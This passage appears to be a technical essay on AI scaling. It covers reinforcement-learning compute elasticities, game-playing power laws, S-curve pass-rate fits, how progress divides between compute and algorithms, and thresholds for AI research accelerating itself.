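They report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning "remain largely unpublished", and they ask companies to disclose how much compute they use after pretraining.

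### Playing strength in board games

Some of the clearest power laws in reinforcement learning come from games. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained agents to play Connect Four and Pentago with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a game by playing against itself. In Pentago, players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. Neumann and Gros measured the agents' playing strength with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

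An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a player's strength, v. The strengths of two players determine the expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score of player 1 = v₁ / (v₁ + v₂)

In both games, the best agents' Elo ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Strength is therefore a power of compute, and the fitted exponent was 0.55 each time:

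v = constant × C^0.55

The ratio of two agents' strengths gives the odds in a match between them, and the compute elasticity of strength is 0.55. Ten times the compute multiplies strength by 3.5 and adds 220 Elo points, so the new agent should score 78 per cent against the old one. With twice the compute it should score 59 per cent. Strength is a better basis for an elasticity than the Elo rating, which, like the capability index, has no natural zero.

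The exponent varies between games. Neumann and Gros calculated an exponent of about 1.3 from results that Jones published in 2021 for the board game Hex. At that value, an agent with twice the compute would score 71 per cent. They could not explain the difference, but suggested that the game or the network design might be responsible. They also warned that better-tuned training could change their own exponents, and considered the power law more important than its exact slope.

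The straight line ended where agents approached perfect play. Before that point, the network's loss on positions from a game-solving program poorly predicted how strength grew. So an exponent for loss could not have replaced one for strength, even in a game where the best move is known.

### Rewards without a regular scale

Most tasks have no opponent, and their rewards can rise unevenly with skill. In the video game StarPilot, an agent earns one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The shape of a curve of points against compute therefore depends partly on the scoring.

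Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by replacing reward with intrinsic performance, the least compute needed to train a model of any size in the same family to the same average reward. If averaging 8 points takes at least 10^15 FLOP, every agent that averages 8 points has an intrinsic performance of 10^15, however much compute its own training took.

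With I for intrinsic performance, N for parameters and M for the number of interactions with the game, they found

I^(−m) = (N₀/N)^a + (M₀/M)^b

where N₀, M₀, a and b are fitted constants and 1/m = 1/a + 1/b. This resembles the loss formula, with one penalty for a small model and another for little experience, and the reciprocals of the exponents add up in the same way. It fitted several video games and a task of recognising handwritten digits, once they had excluded the early part of training.

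But intrinsic performance cannot measure the return to compute, because its compute elasticity along the line of best runs is 1 by definition, as it is for capability defined as effective compute. We have to return to a measure from the game to learn how much better the agents play.

In CoinRun, an agent either collects the coin at the end of a level or fails, so its performance can be measured by the ratio of failures to successes. This ratio fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.40 in one difficulty mode and −0.48 in the other. (The paper's main text and appendix differ on which mode had which exponent.) The odds of success therefore have a compute elasticity of 0.40 to 0.48, and ten times the compute multiplies them by 2.5 to 3.

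Hilton and colleagues also studied rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them. In the digit task, they varied how far ahead the training method counted rewards when crediting an action. The number of interactions needed to reach a 1 per cent failure rate grew roughly linearly with that distance. If a delay multiplies the necessary compute by the same factor at every level of skill, the elasticity does not change. Hilton and colleagues caution against relying on their exact exponents, partly because they did not tune a separate run for every compute budget.

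Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) handled the irregular rewards differently in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, by adapting Elo ratings to single-player games. In the games StarPilot and Craftax, their fitted laws accurately predicted performance in runs with up to a hundred times more compute.

### An S-curve with a ceiling

For language models, Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate, which is the share of attempts at a set of problems that succeed. They held 1,000 mathematics problems out of training and had the model attempt each one 16 times at every test. With p for the pass rate and p₀ for its starting value, they fitted

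p = p₀ + (A − p₀) × f

f = 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

A and B have new meanings here. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, B is the steepness of the curve, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. The share of the way to the ceiling is f. Rearranging the second line gives f/(1 − f) = (C/C_mid)^B, so f follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute. The gain, p − p₀, is proportional to f and has the same elasticity:

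d ln(p − p₀) / d ln C = B(1 − f)

The remaining distance to the ceiling is proportional to 1 − f, so its elasticity is −Bf. In the study's largest run, B was 1.70, which gives the following values.

| Share of the way to the ceiling | Elasticity of the gain | Elasticity of the remaining distance | Share after doubling compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 | −0.17 | 27% |
| 50% | 0.85 | −0.85 | 76% |
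| 90% | 0.17 | −1.53 | 97% |

These are elasticities of the gain. The elasticity of the pass rate itself is the elasticity of the gain multiplied by (p − p₀)/p. The ceiling in the largest run was 64.5 per cent. If the model had started at 30 per cent (an invented figure), it would have solved 47 per cent of the problems when it was halfway to the ceiling, and the elasticity of its pass rate would have been 0.31.

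That run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, out of more than 400,000 in the whole study. Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the rest of the run. A power law fitted to the same results predicted a ceiling of 100 per cent. When the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the power law's ceiling fell to 74 per cent, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5 per cent.

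Predicting the second half of a run from the first extrapolates compute by only a factor of two. For a larger model, the extrapolation ran from 16,000 to 45,000 hours, just under a factor of three. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports reliable predictions in mathematics up to twice the fitted compute, but more erratic results in coding and planning.

The elasticity can also be substantially wrong even when the predicted pass rate is accurate. Repeated runs suggested an error margin of about 2 percentage points for the ceiling. Suppose the model that started at 30 per cent has reached 61 per cent. With a ceiling of 64.5 per cent, the elasticity of its gain is 0.17. If B stays the same, a ceiling of 62.5 per cent gives 0.08 and a ceiling of 66.5 per cent gives 0.26. In practice B changes too, which partly offsets the effect. A fit to all 100,000 hours gave a ceiling of 65.5 per cent and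 a B of 1.56, for an elasticity of 0.20.

Many training runs stop before a ceiling is visible, so several research teams fit a straight line in the logarithm of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* finds that this line and the S-curve each explain more than 99 per cent of the variation within the fitted range. A short run therefore cannot show which is right, but the two imply different elasticities. On the straight line, if the gain begins at compute C₀ and grows in proportion to ln(C/C₀), its elasticity is 1/ln(C/C₀), or 0.43 at ten times C₀ and 0.22 at a hundred times. This elasticity falls slowly and never reaches zero, while the elasticity from the S-curve eventually falls as a power of compute.

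### What the ceiling depends on

The exponent γ is measured across models whose size grows with the budget, whereas the S-curve follows one model of fixed size through repeated passes over the same problems. So although B is almost ten times γ, reinforcement learning does not necessarily respond almost ten times as strongly to compute as pretraining does. When Khatri and colleagues trained the larger model, a version of Meta's Llama 4, it had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer who enlarges the model as the budget grows can therefore expect a higher elasticity near the ceiling than B(1 − f).

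The training method also affects the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 per cent in one comparison. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, as did larger batches. Some methods that looked better on small budgets were worse on large ones.

The idea of effective compute, which treats a better algorithm as a multiple of compute, fits these results poorly. If one method levels off at 52 per cent and another at 61, no amount of extra compute will take the first method to 60 per cent, so the better method's compute-equivalent gain at that level is infinite. The idea still works for improvements that only make the curve rise sooner. According to Khatri and colleagues, many common choices, such as how to average the training signal over attempts, mainly have this effect.

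### Is reinforcement learning a poor use of compute?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning yields little for the compute it takes. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot scores on the AIME mathematics competition, one against training compute and the other against inference compute (the compute a model uses to answer). OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but both seemed to cover a factor of about 100. Over that range, more inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. At the rate for reinforcement learning, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 shows a similar rate, with scores rising from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase.

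Turning these changes into odds gives their elasticities. Going from 20 to 80 per cent multiplies the odds by 16, so

- for reinforcement learning, the elasticity of the odds is ln 16 / ln 10,000 ≈ 0.30,
- for inference, it is ln 16 / ln 100 ≈ 0.60.

The o3 chart gives 0.33 for reinforcement learning. None of these numbers looks especially low next to the 0.34 that Mertens and colleagues found for the odds on MMLU-Pro, mostly from pretraining. But the tests differ, and the steepness of their curves may differ too.

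To compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, Ord also estimates that increasing inference compute 1,000-fold has about the same effect as increasing training compute 100-fold. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Its elasticity would then be a third of pretraining's. Ord attributes the difference to feedback, which pretraining provides on every token, while reinforcement learning may only indicate whether a long attempt at a problem was right or wrong. He estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

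He argues that companies still got a good return because they started out spending so little on reinforcement learning. Multiplying a tiny budget by ten hardly changes the total cost of training. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, multiplying its budget by ten makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. He thought that leading companies were close to that point. *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, a preprint of the argument, concludes that most further gains from this approach will require models to write many more tokens per answer.

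Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that inference often gives a better return on tasks a model can already solve with enough of it, but objects that the figure of 10,000 comes from a few points on unlabelled axes. It adds that the method developed by Khatri's team has more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used older method, although at much smaller scales than those of o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it was a small part of the budget, and methods have probably improved since.

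The essay's other objection is that inference costs do not stay high. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten a year. The decline matters for companies' budgets but does not affect the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute.

The objection about methods is the more important one. If a new method changes the slope as well as the starting point, 0.30 describes OpenAI's training in 2024 and early 2025, and other methods will have other elasticities. The S-curve supports this reading. With the invented starting rate of 30 per cent, the odds of a correct answer have a compute elasticity of 0.59 halfway to the ceiling and 0.22 nine tenths of the way there. That range includes 0.30, but also values nearly twice as large. The ratio to pretraining has even weaker support, because it combines estimates from different tasks,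 and Jones's evidence comes from board games.

### Combining two training budgets

Suppose a developer spends C_p on pretraining and C_r on reinforcement learning, so that total training compute is C = C_p + C_r. Let a_p and a_r be the elasticities of capability with respect to each, and let s be the share that goes to reinforcement learning, C_r/C. For small changes,

d ln Y = a_p × d ln C_p + a_r × d ln C_r

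d ln C = (1 − s) × d ln C_p + s × d ln C_r

The elasticity with respect to total compute is the first line divided by the second. It equals a_p + a_r if both budgets grow by the same percentage, a_r/s if only the reinforcement learning budget grows, and a_p/(1 − s) if only the pretraining budget grows.

The division by s explains how the same kind of training can look efficient one year and inefficient the next. In the table, a_r is fixed at 0.30 and pretraining compute is held constant. Each row shows a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which doubles the odds of a correct answer.

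| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Total compute multiplied by | Average elasticity with respect to total compute |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.09 | 8.1 |
| From 0.1 to 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| From 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 0.41 |
| From 10 to 100 | 9.2 | 0.31 |

An analyst who saw only total compute and scores would find that the elasticity had fallen from 8.1 to 0.41, although the return to reinforcement learning had not changed.

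The best split makes an extra unit of compute equally useful in both places, so that a_r/s = a_p/(1 − s). Solving for s gives

s = a_r / (a_p + a_r)

If the elasticity is 0.30 for reinforcement learning and, using Ord's ratio, 0.90 for pretraining, a quarter of the compute should go to reinforcement learning. At that split, the elasticity with respect to total compute is 1.2, whether the added compute goes to pretraining or reinforcement learning. By these figures, the 3.75 per cent that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero would be far too little. When reinforcement learning is close to a ceiling, its elasticity, a_r, is small, and so is the best share of compute to give it.

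The two elasticities have to describe the same finished model. More pretraining gives reinforcement learning a better starting point and possibly a higher ceiling, so a_p should include that benefit. Measuring a_p this way means pretraining several models with different amounts of compute, giving each the same reinforcement learning, and comparing them afterwards. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work the scaling laws that cover both stages.

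Slopes from existing model families may already include the effects of both pretraining and reinforcement learning compute. A larger model needs more compute to generate and learn from the same number of attempts. If a developer trains every model in a family on the same text and the same number of equally long attempts, both compute budgets grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and the slope against pretraining compute measures a_p + a_r. Adding a separate term for reinforcement learning would then count its contribution twice.

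## How the elasticity divides progress between compute and algorithms

AI models improve from year to year because developers use more training compute and because they have better algorithms and data. The compute slope, k, determines how much of the improvement to credit to each. The calculation is sensitive to k and assumes that better algorithms leave k unchanged, but experiments with older and newer kinds of neural network suggest that they sometimes change it.

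### One year of progress

According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the capability of the best models rises by 0.55 index units a year. Suppose that their training compute grows fivefold a year, the top of the usual range of four- to fivefold. With the mean slope of 0.168 from Meta's model families, compute contributes

k × ln 5 = 0.168 × 1.61 ≈ 0.27 units a year

Ho and colleagues measured the contribution of algorithms by calculating the remainder b = I − k ln C for each model, where I is the model's capability. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. The contributions of compute and algorithms add up to 0.57 units a year, which is close to the observed 0.55 and would equal it if compute grew about 4.5-fold a year.

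Compute therefore accounts for 48 per cent of the progress and algorithms for 52 per cent. These shares do not depend on the units of the index. Using the fitted link between the index and the time horizon, compute multiplies the horizon by 2.7 a year and algorithms multiply it by 3.0.

One year of better algorithms is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The table repeats this calculation using each family's slope and remainder. The algorithmic efficiency gains are the published values, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

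| Family | k | Units a year from compute | Units a year from algorithms | Compute's share | Efficiency gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 49% | 5 times (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 55% | 4 times (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 33% | 20 times (7 to 50) |
| Mean slope | 0.168 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 48% | 6 times |

Between LLaMA 3.1 and LLaMA 2, k and compute's share both rise by a factor of about 1.7, but the efficiency gain falls by a factor of five. The share is steadier because an error in k affects the efficiency gain twice, although people usually quote the efficiency gain.

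The estimate also depends on which models are tracked. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose from 6 to 9 times a year. A small model can set a record for b while being far less capable than the best models, so the figure of 6 is more relevant to progress at the frontier, and the figure of 9 to the compute needed to reproduce an older model's abilities.

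Algorithms in the narrow sense may account for only part of this share, because b includes anything that makes a model better at the same compute. In an essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho points out that efficiency gains of ten times a year would compound to a factor of a million between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. He doubts that changes in network design can explain a gain that large, and thinks much of it comes from better training data, including text written by other models.

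### Why frontier data cannot separate the two

It might seem simpler to estimate k from the best models of each year, whose compute and capability have both risen enormously. The difficulty is that their algorithms have improved at the same time. If ln C grows by g_C a year and b by g_b, then capability grows by

g_I = k × g_C + g_b

and a steady trend at the frontier reveals only the total. With g_I at 0.55 and fivefold growth in compute, a slope of 0.34 with no algorithmic progress fits perfectly. So does a slope of zero with algorithms adding 0.55 units a year, and so does every combination in between. Economists call this an identification problem. More years of the same trend would not solve it.

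Separating the effect of compute from that of release date requires models released at the same time with different amounts of compute, or models with the same compute released at different times. The fewer such models there are, the less precise the estimate. If the correlation between log compute and release date is 0.9, the standard error of k is 2.3 times as large as it would be with no correlation. If the correlation is 0.99, it is 7 times as large.

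Even with enough variation, the estimate can be biased. It will be too high if the companies with the most compute also have the best researchers, and too low if small models attract attention, and so enter the dataset, only when they are unusually good for their size. According to the Epoch AI essay, Whitfill has argued that such problems could make the true rate of algorithmic progress up to nine times slower than one of Ho's earlier papers estimated.

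Published estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth in pretraining, including their error bars, range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess for all stages of training is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. If effective compute determines capability, compute's share of progress is g_C / (g_C + g_A), where g_C and g_A are the logarithmic growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows fivefold a year, its share is 41 per cent at Ho's best guess, 70 per cent if efficiency grows 2 times a year, and 29 per cent if it grows 50 times. If progress totals 0.55 units a year, Ho's best guess implies that k is 0.55 / (ln 5 + ln 10), or 0.14, which is within the range of the family slopes.

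### Holding algorithms fixed

Slopes within a model family avoid most of the identification problem and measure capability directly, at scales not far below the frontier. However, Ho and colleagues had to apply an average slope from three Meta families to every other company and year. They acknowledge that better algorithms might change k itself, but they did not have enough data to test this.

Statistical controls for release date and developer allow an analysis to include far more models, but they are weak where a developer's advantage varies with scale, as it can. Mertens and colleagues used such controls and credited 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance to compute. That share does not contradict the 48 per cent, because it describes the whole level of performance, counted from a very small starting budget, while the 48 per cent describes the gain made each year.

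Researchers can also train models themselves with old and new algorithms, using the same text and a measured amount of compute. This gives the cleanest comparison, but few can afford to do it with large models. Testing one innovation at a time can also mislead. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues reverted four features of a modern transformer to older versions. Multiplying the separate effects suggested that the modern features together reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5, but reverting all four at once showed a factor of only 1.33. They suspect that an old component works worse in a modern network than it did with the components it was chosen to work with. Combining the gains claimed in individual papers would therefore exaggerate progress.

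Family slopes are probably the best of these methods for dividing recent frontier progress between compute and algorithms, and slopes from more companies would be the most useful new data. Controlled experiments are better for testing whether algorithms change the slope.

### When compute also pays for better algorithms

Growth accounting treats better algorithms as if they arrived independently of compute. In practice, researchers test ideas by training models, so a company with more compute can test more ideas. Whitfill and colleagues include this link in their model of the time horizon. They assume that algorithmic efficiency A improves at the rate

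dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

where X is the compute used for experiments, λ is the strength of its effect and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to X^λ / A^β. It can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as X^λ, which means that

g_A = (λ/β) × g_X

If compute for training and compute for experiments both grow at the rate g, the time horizon grows at

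g_horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

This formula contains two responses to compute. The elasticity with algorithms held fixed is ε, which Whitfill and colleagues estimate at 0.454 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Working backwards from their growth rates earlier gave 0.49. The total response, ε × (1 + λ/β), also includes the effect of better algorithms that extra compute helps researchers find. It is about 1, because OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of its models have grown at nearly the same rate.

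A developer who makes one training run ten times larger with today's algorithms can therefore expect the horizon to grow by a factor of 2.8. If the developer also has ten times the compute for experiments, they can expect the horizon to grow by a factor of about ten once those experiments have led to better algorithms.

Training compute directly accounts for 45 per cent of the growth in this model, much as in the calculation with the index. But algorithmic progress would also fade if compute stopped growing, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, rather than cutting it by only 23 per cent. Forecasters therefore can't infer from a growth-accounting share what would happen without the extra compute.

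The result depends on the assumption that compute is the only input to algorithmic research. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption partly for simplicity, and they point out that it rules out an acceleration driven by software alone. They also consider a version with researchers as a second input, using estimates for OpenAI in which labour has about two thirds of the weight and λ/β is 0.95. With these estimates, the total response to compute is 0.60, compared with 0.89 if compute were the only input. They calculate that if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent. The reduction is still close to half because staff numbers have grown much more slowly than compute.

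Their forecasts are more sensitive to the shape of the curve. A constant elasticity explains 95 per cent of the variation within the two families, after they correct for how each developer balanced parameters against text. An elasticity that falls as compute grows explains 97 per cent. Compared with continued growth at the past rate, OpenAI's spending projections imply that a one-week horizon arrives two years later with the constant elasticity and seven years later with the falling elasticity.

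### Algorithms that change the exponent

All the calculations so far assume that a better algorithm shifts the line relating capability to log compute without changing its slope, so it reduces the compute needed by the same factor for small and large models. If the algorithm also makes the line steeper, the saving grows with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for such changes by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the networks most used for language before transformers appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, whereas a transformer can access any earlier token directly. They trained models of both kinds, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on the same collection of web pages and tuned the learning rate separately for each. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats from the lowest losses at each compute budget above 10^16 FLOP and fitted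 a power law to the results.

The compute exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the version with four older features and 0.067 for the LSTM. The later refinements barely affected the exponent, but the switch from LSTMs to transformers raised it by 39 per cent. (The transformer's exponent is close to the value of about 0.1 that Porian and colleagues found, and well below the 0.178 of the Chinchilla refit.)

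To see why the saving grows, write the two fitted curves as

LSTM: L − E = B₁ × C^(−γ₁)

transformer: L − E = B₂ × C^(−γ₂)

The LSTM reaches the loss of a transformer trained with compute C if it has a budget C′ such that B₁ × C′^(−γ₁) = B₂ × C^(−γ₂). Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the saving:

C′/C = (B₁/B₂)^(1/γ₁) × C^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the saving is constant. With exponents of 0.093 and 0.067, the saving grows as the 0.39 power of compute, so it increases by a factor of 2.4 each time compute increases tenfold. The fitted curves imply that a transformer trained with 10^16 FLOP matches an LSTM trained with 15 times as much compute. At 10^22 FLOP, the LSTM would need about 3,200 times as much.

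This growth could account for most of the efficiency gains that earlier studies attributed to a steady stream of inventions. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. By combining their own experiments with results from other studies, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain over the same period. Two changes that matter more at larger scale, the switch to transformers and a better balance between parameters and training text, contributed a factor of 2,700, or 89 per cent of this total when measured in logarithms. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6.

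A revised version of the study puts the total at 3,360 times, but even its order of magnitude is uncertain. Ho objects in the Epoch AI essay that the LSTM experiments stop below 10^17 FLOP, while the extrapolation runs to about 10^23. In the study's sensitivity check, changing the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held at its measured value. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning transformers than LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

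It is more certain that the saving grows at all, because the growth appears within the range of the experiments. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3 nats and 26 times less to reach 4.4. It is harder to know how many other innovations behave this way. The experiments leave out training data and everything after pretraining, and Ho notes that capabilities have lately improved without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms would not explain.

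When an algorithm's efficiency advantage grows with scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year by the same method but with more compute. The model's efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Because the method never changes, the 63 per cent annual gain comes entirely from growth in compute.

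### No unique split

When the exponent changes, growth accounting no longer gives a single split between compute and algorithms. On the fitted curves, moving from an LSTM with 10^16 FLOP to a modern transformer with 10^22 FLOP lowers the reducible loss from 3.36 to 0.78 nats. Compute's share of this improvement, measured in logarithms, depends on whether the compute is added before or after the switch to transformers.

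| Order of the changes | Reducible loss after the first change | Credit to compute | Credit to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute, then the transformer | 1.33 nats | 63% | 37% |
| The transformer, then more compute | 2.80 nats | 88% | 12% |

Both rows are correct. A quarter of the improvement comes from having the new algorithm and the extra compute together, and any rule for dividing that quarter between them is a convention. With parallel shifts there is no joint effect, and the order makes no difference.

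Changing exponents also undermine the assumption, on which Cunningham and colleagues rely, that one per cent more algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as one per cent more compute. Let A be the transformer's saving relative to the LSTM, so that its reducible loss is

L − E = B₁ × (A × C)^(−γ₁)

With compute held fixed, a 1 per cent increase in algorithmic efficiency, A, lowers the loss by 0.067 per cent (γ₁). A 1 per cent increase in compute lowers it by 0.093 per cent, because A rises too. Using the exponent from a scaling-law study of transformers for both would overstate the effect of algorithmic efficiency by 39 per cent.

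The mismatch disappears if analysts measure efficiency relative to the current transformer and new algorithms leave its exponent unchanged. Equal elasticities are therefore a reasonable assumption for small refinements of existing methods, but a poor one for a decade that includes a change of architecture. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the two elasticities can diverge if algorithmic progress depends on scale.

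### Comparing each model with its predecessor

Scale dependence matters most for predictions that AI systems could accelerate AI research through software alone. In that scenario, algorithms improve much faster than training compute grows, so the relevant efficiency gain is the one at roughly constant compute. Past efficiency gains overstate that gain if developers enlarged their training runs after discovering the algorithms.

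Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this bias exists but argues that it is small in practice. He expects that AI companies compare each leading model with the one before, which leaves little time for compute to grow. He illustrates this with numbers that he says are made up:

- A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 FLOP, so the efficiency gain appears to be 3.3 times.
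- To remove the bias, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. Matching that one with the 2025 algorithms would take 2.5 × 10^25, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5 times.

The correction lowers the logarithmic growth rate by 24 per cent. The exponents for LSTMs and transformers imply a larger correction. If the saving grows as the 0.39 power of compute, tripling compute inflates it by a factor of 1.5. The gain at constant compute is then 2.2 times instead of 3.3, and the growth rate is 35 per cent lower. Few years bring a change as large as the arrival of transformers, so the usual bias is probably smaller.

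The argument is convincing for comparisons between successive models, but Davidson is only guessing that companies measure progress this way, and he asks them to publish the figures. The argument also does not apply to estimates based on many years of public models, during which compute grew by several orders of magnitude. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues takes its rate of algorithmic progress from such a study.

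### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, progress in capability accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if

r × ρ × ε > 1

Here r is the return to research, ρ is the percentage rise in research effort caused by a one per cent rise in capability, and ε is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, which this version assumes is constant. They estimate r as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

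If capability is defined as the exponential of the ECI, ρ must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per ECI point, when the elasticity is 6.5, and 25 per cent when it is 4.0, the family slope. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise the productivity of Anthropic's research by more than about 15 per cent in the first case and 25 per cent in the second.

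However, replacing 6.5 with 4.0 and leaving r at 1 is inconsistent, because the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the elasticity too. Since r is g_A divided by the growth rate of research effort, g_R, the condition becomes

ρ > g_R / (ε × g_A)

The denominator is the number of ECI points that algorithms add each year, which the decomposition measures. The next table subtracts the contribution of fivefold growth in compute from the observed 0.55 units (13.1 ECI points) a year. Research effort triples each year in every row.

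| Elasticity (ECI points per e-fold) | Points a year from compute | Points a year from algorithms | Implied efficiency gain a year | Required boost to research per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 (LLaMA 3.1) | 4.7 | 8.4 | 18 times | 13% |
| 4.0 (mean of families) | 6.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 times | 17% |
| 4.8 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 3.1 times | 20% |
| 6.5 | 10.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 times | 42% |

A lower elasticity makes the threshold easier to reach in this calculation, but harder in the simpler one. If compute accounts for less of past progress, algorithms account for more, and each point from algorithms has taken less research effort. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and compute grows fivefold, the observed gain of 13.1 points a year implies an elasticity of about 4.8. An elasticity of 6.5 would imply a gain of 17.6 points. If compute grows fourfold instead, the threshold in the last row falls to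 27 per cent. The threshold in the second row is less sensitive to compute growth and falls to 15 per cent.

Scale dependence raises all these thresholds, because some past gains from algorithms would not have occurred at constant compute. The 24 per cent correction from the invented example raises the 17 per cent threshold to 22 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the evidence from Gundlach's team as algorithmic progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. If progress without more compute would continue only at the small-scale rate, the threshold becomes 37 per cent.

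The growth of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort now grows fivefold a year without speeding up algorithmic progress, the 17 per cent rises to 24 per cent.

The estimated actual boost, about 9 per cent per point, is below all these thresholds. It comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released when studies had not yet shown a clear benefit, and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives a factor of about 1.09 per point, the sixteenth root of 4. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineering does not speed up all of research by the same factor.

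But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and they believe the effect of each point has been growing. If the first 12 points had doubled productivity and the last four had doubled it again, the recent boost would be about 19 per cent per point. That is above the 17 per cent threshold for the family slope, but below the threshold of 22 to 37 per cent that allows for scale dependence.
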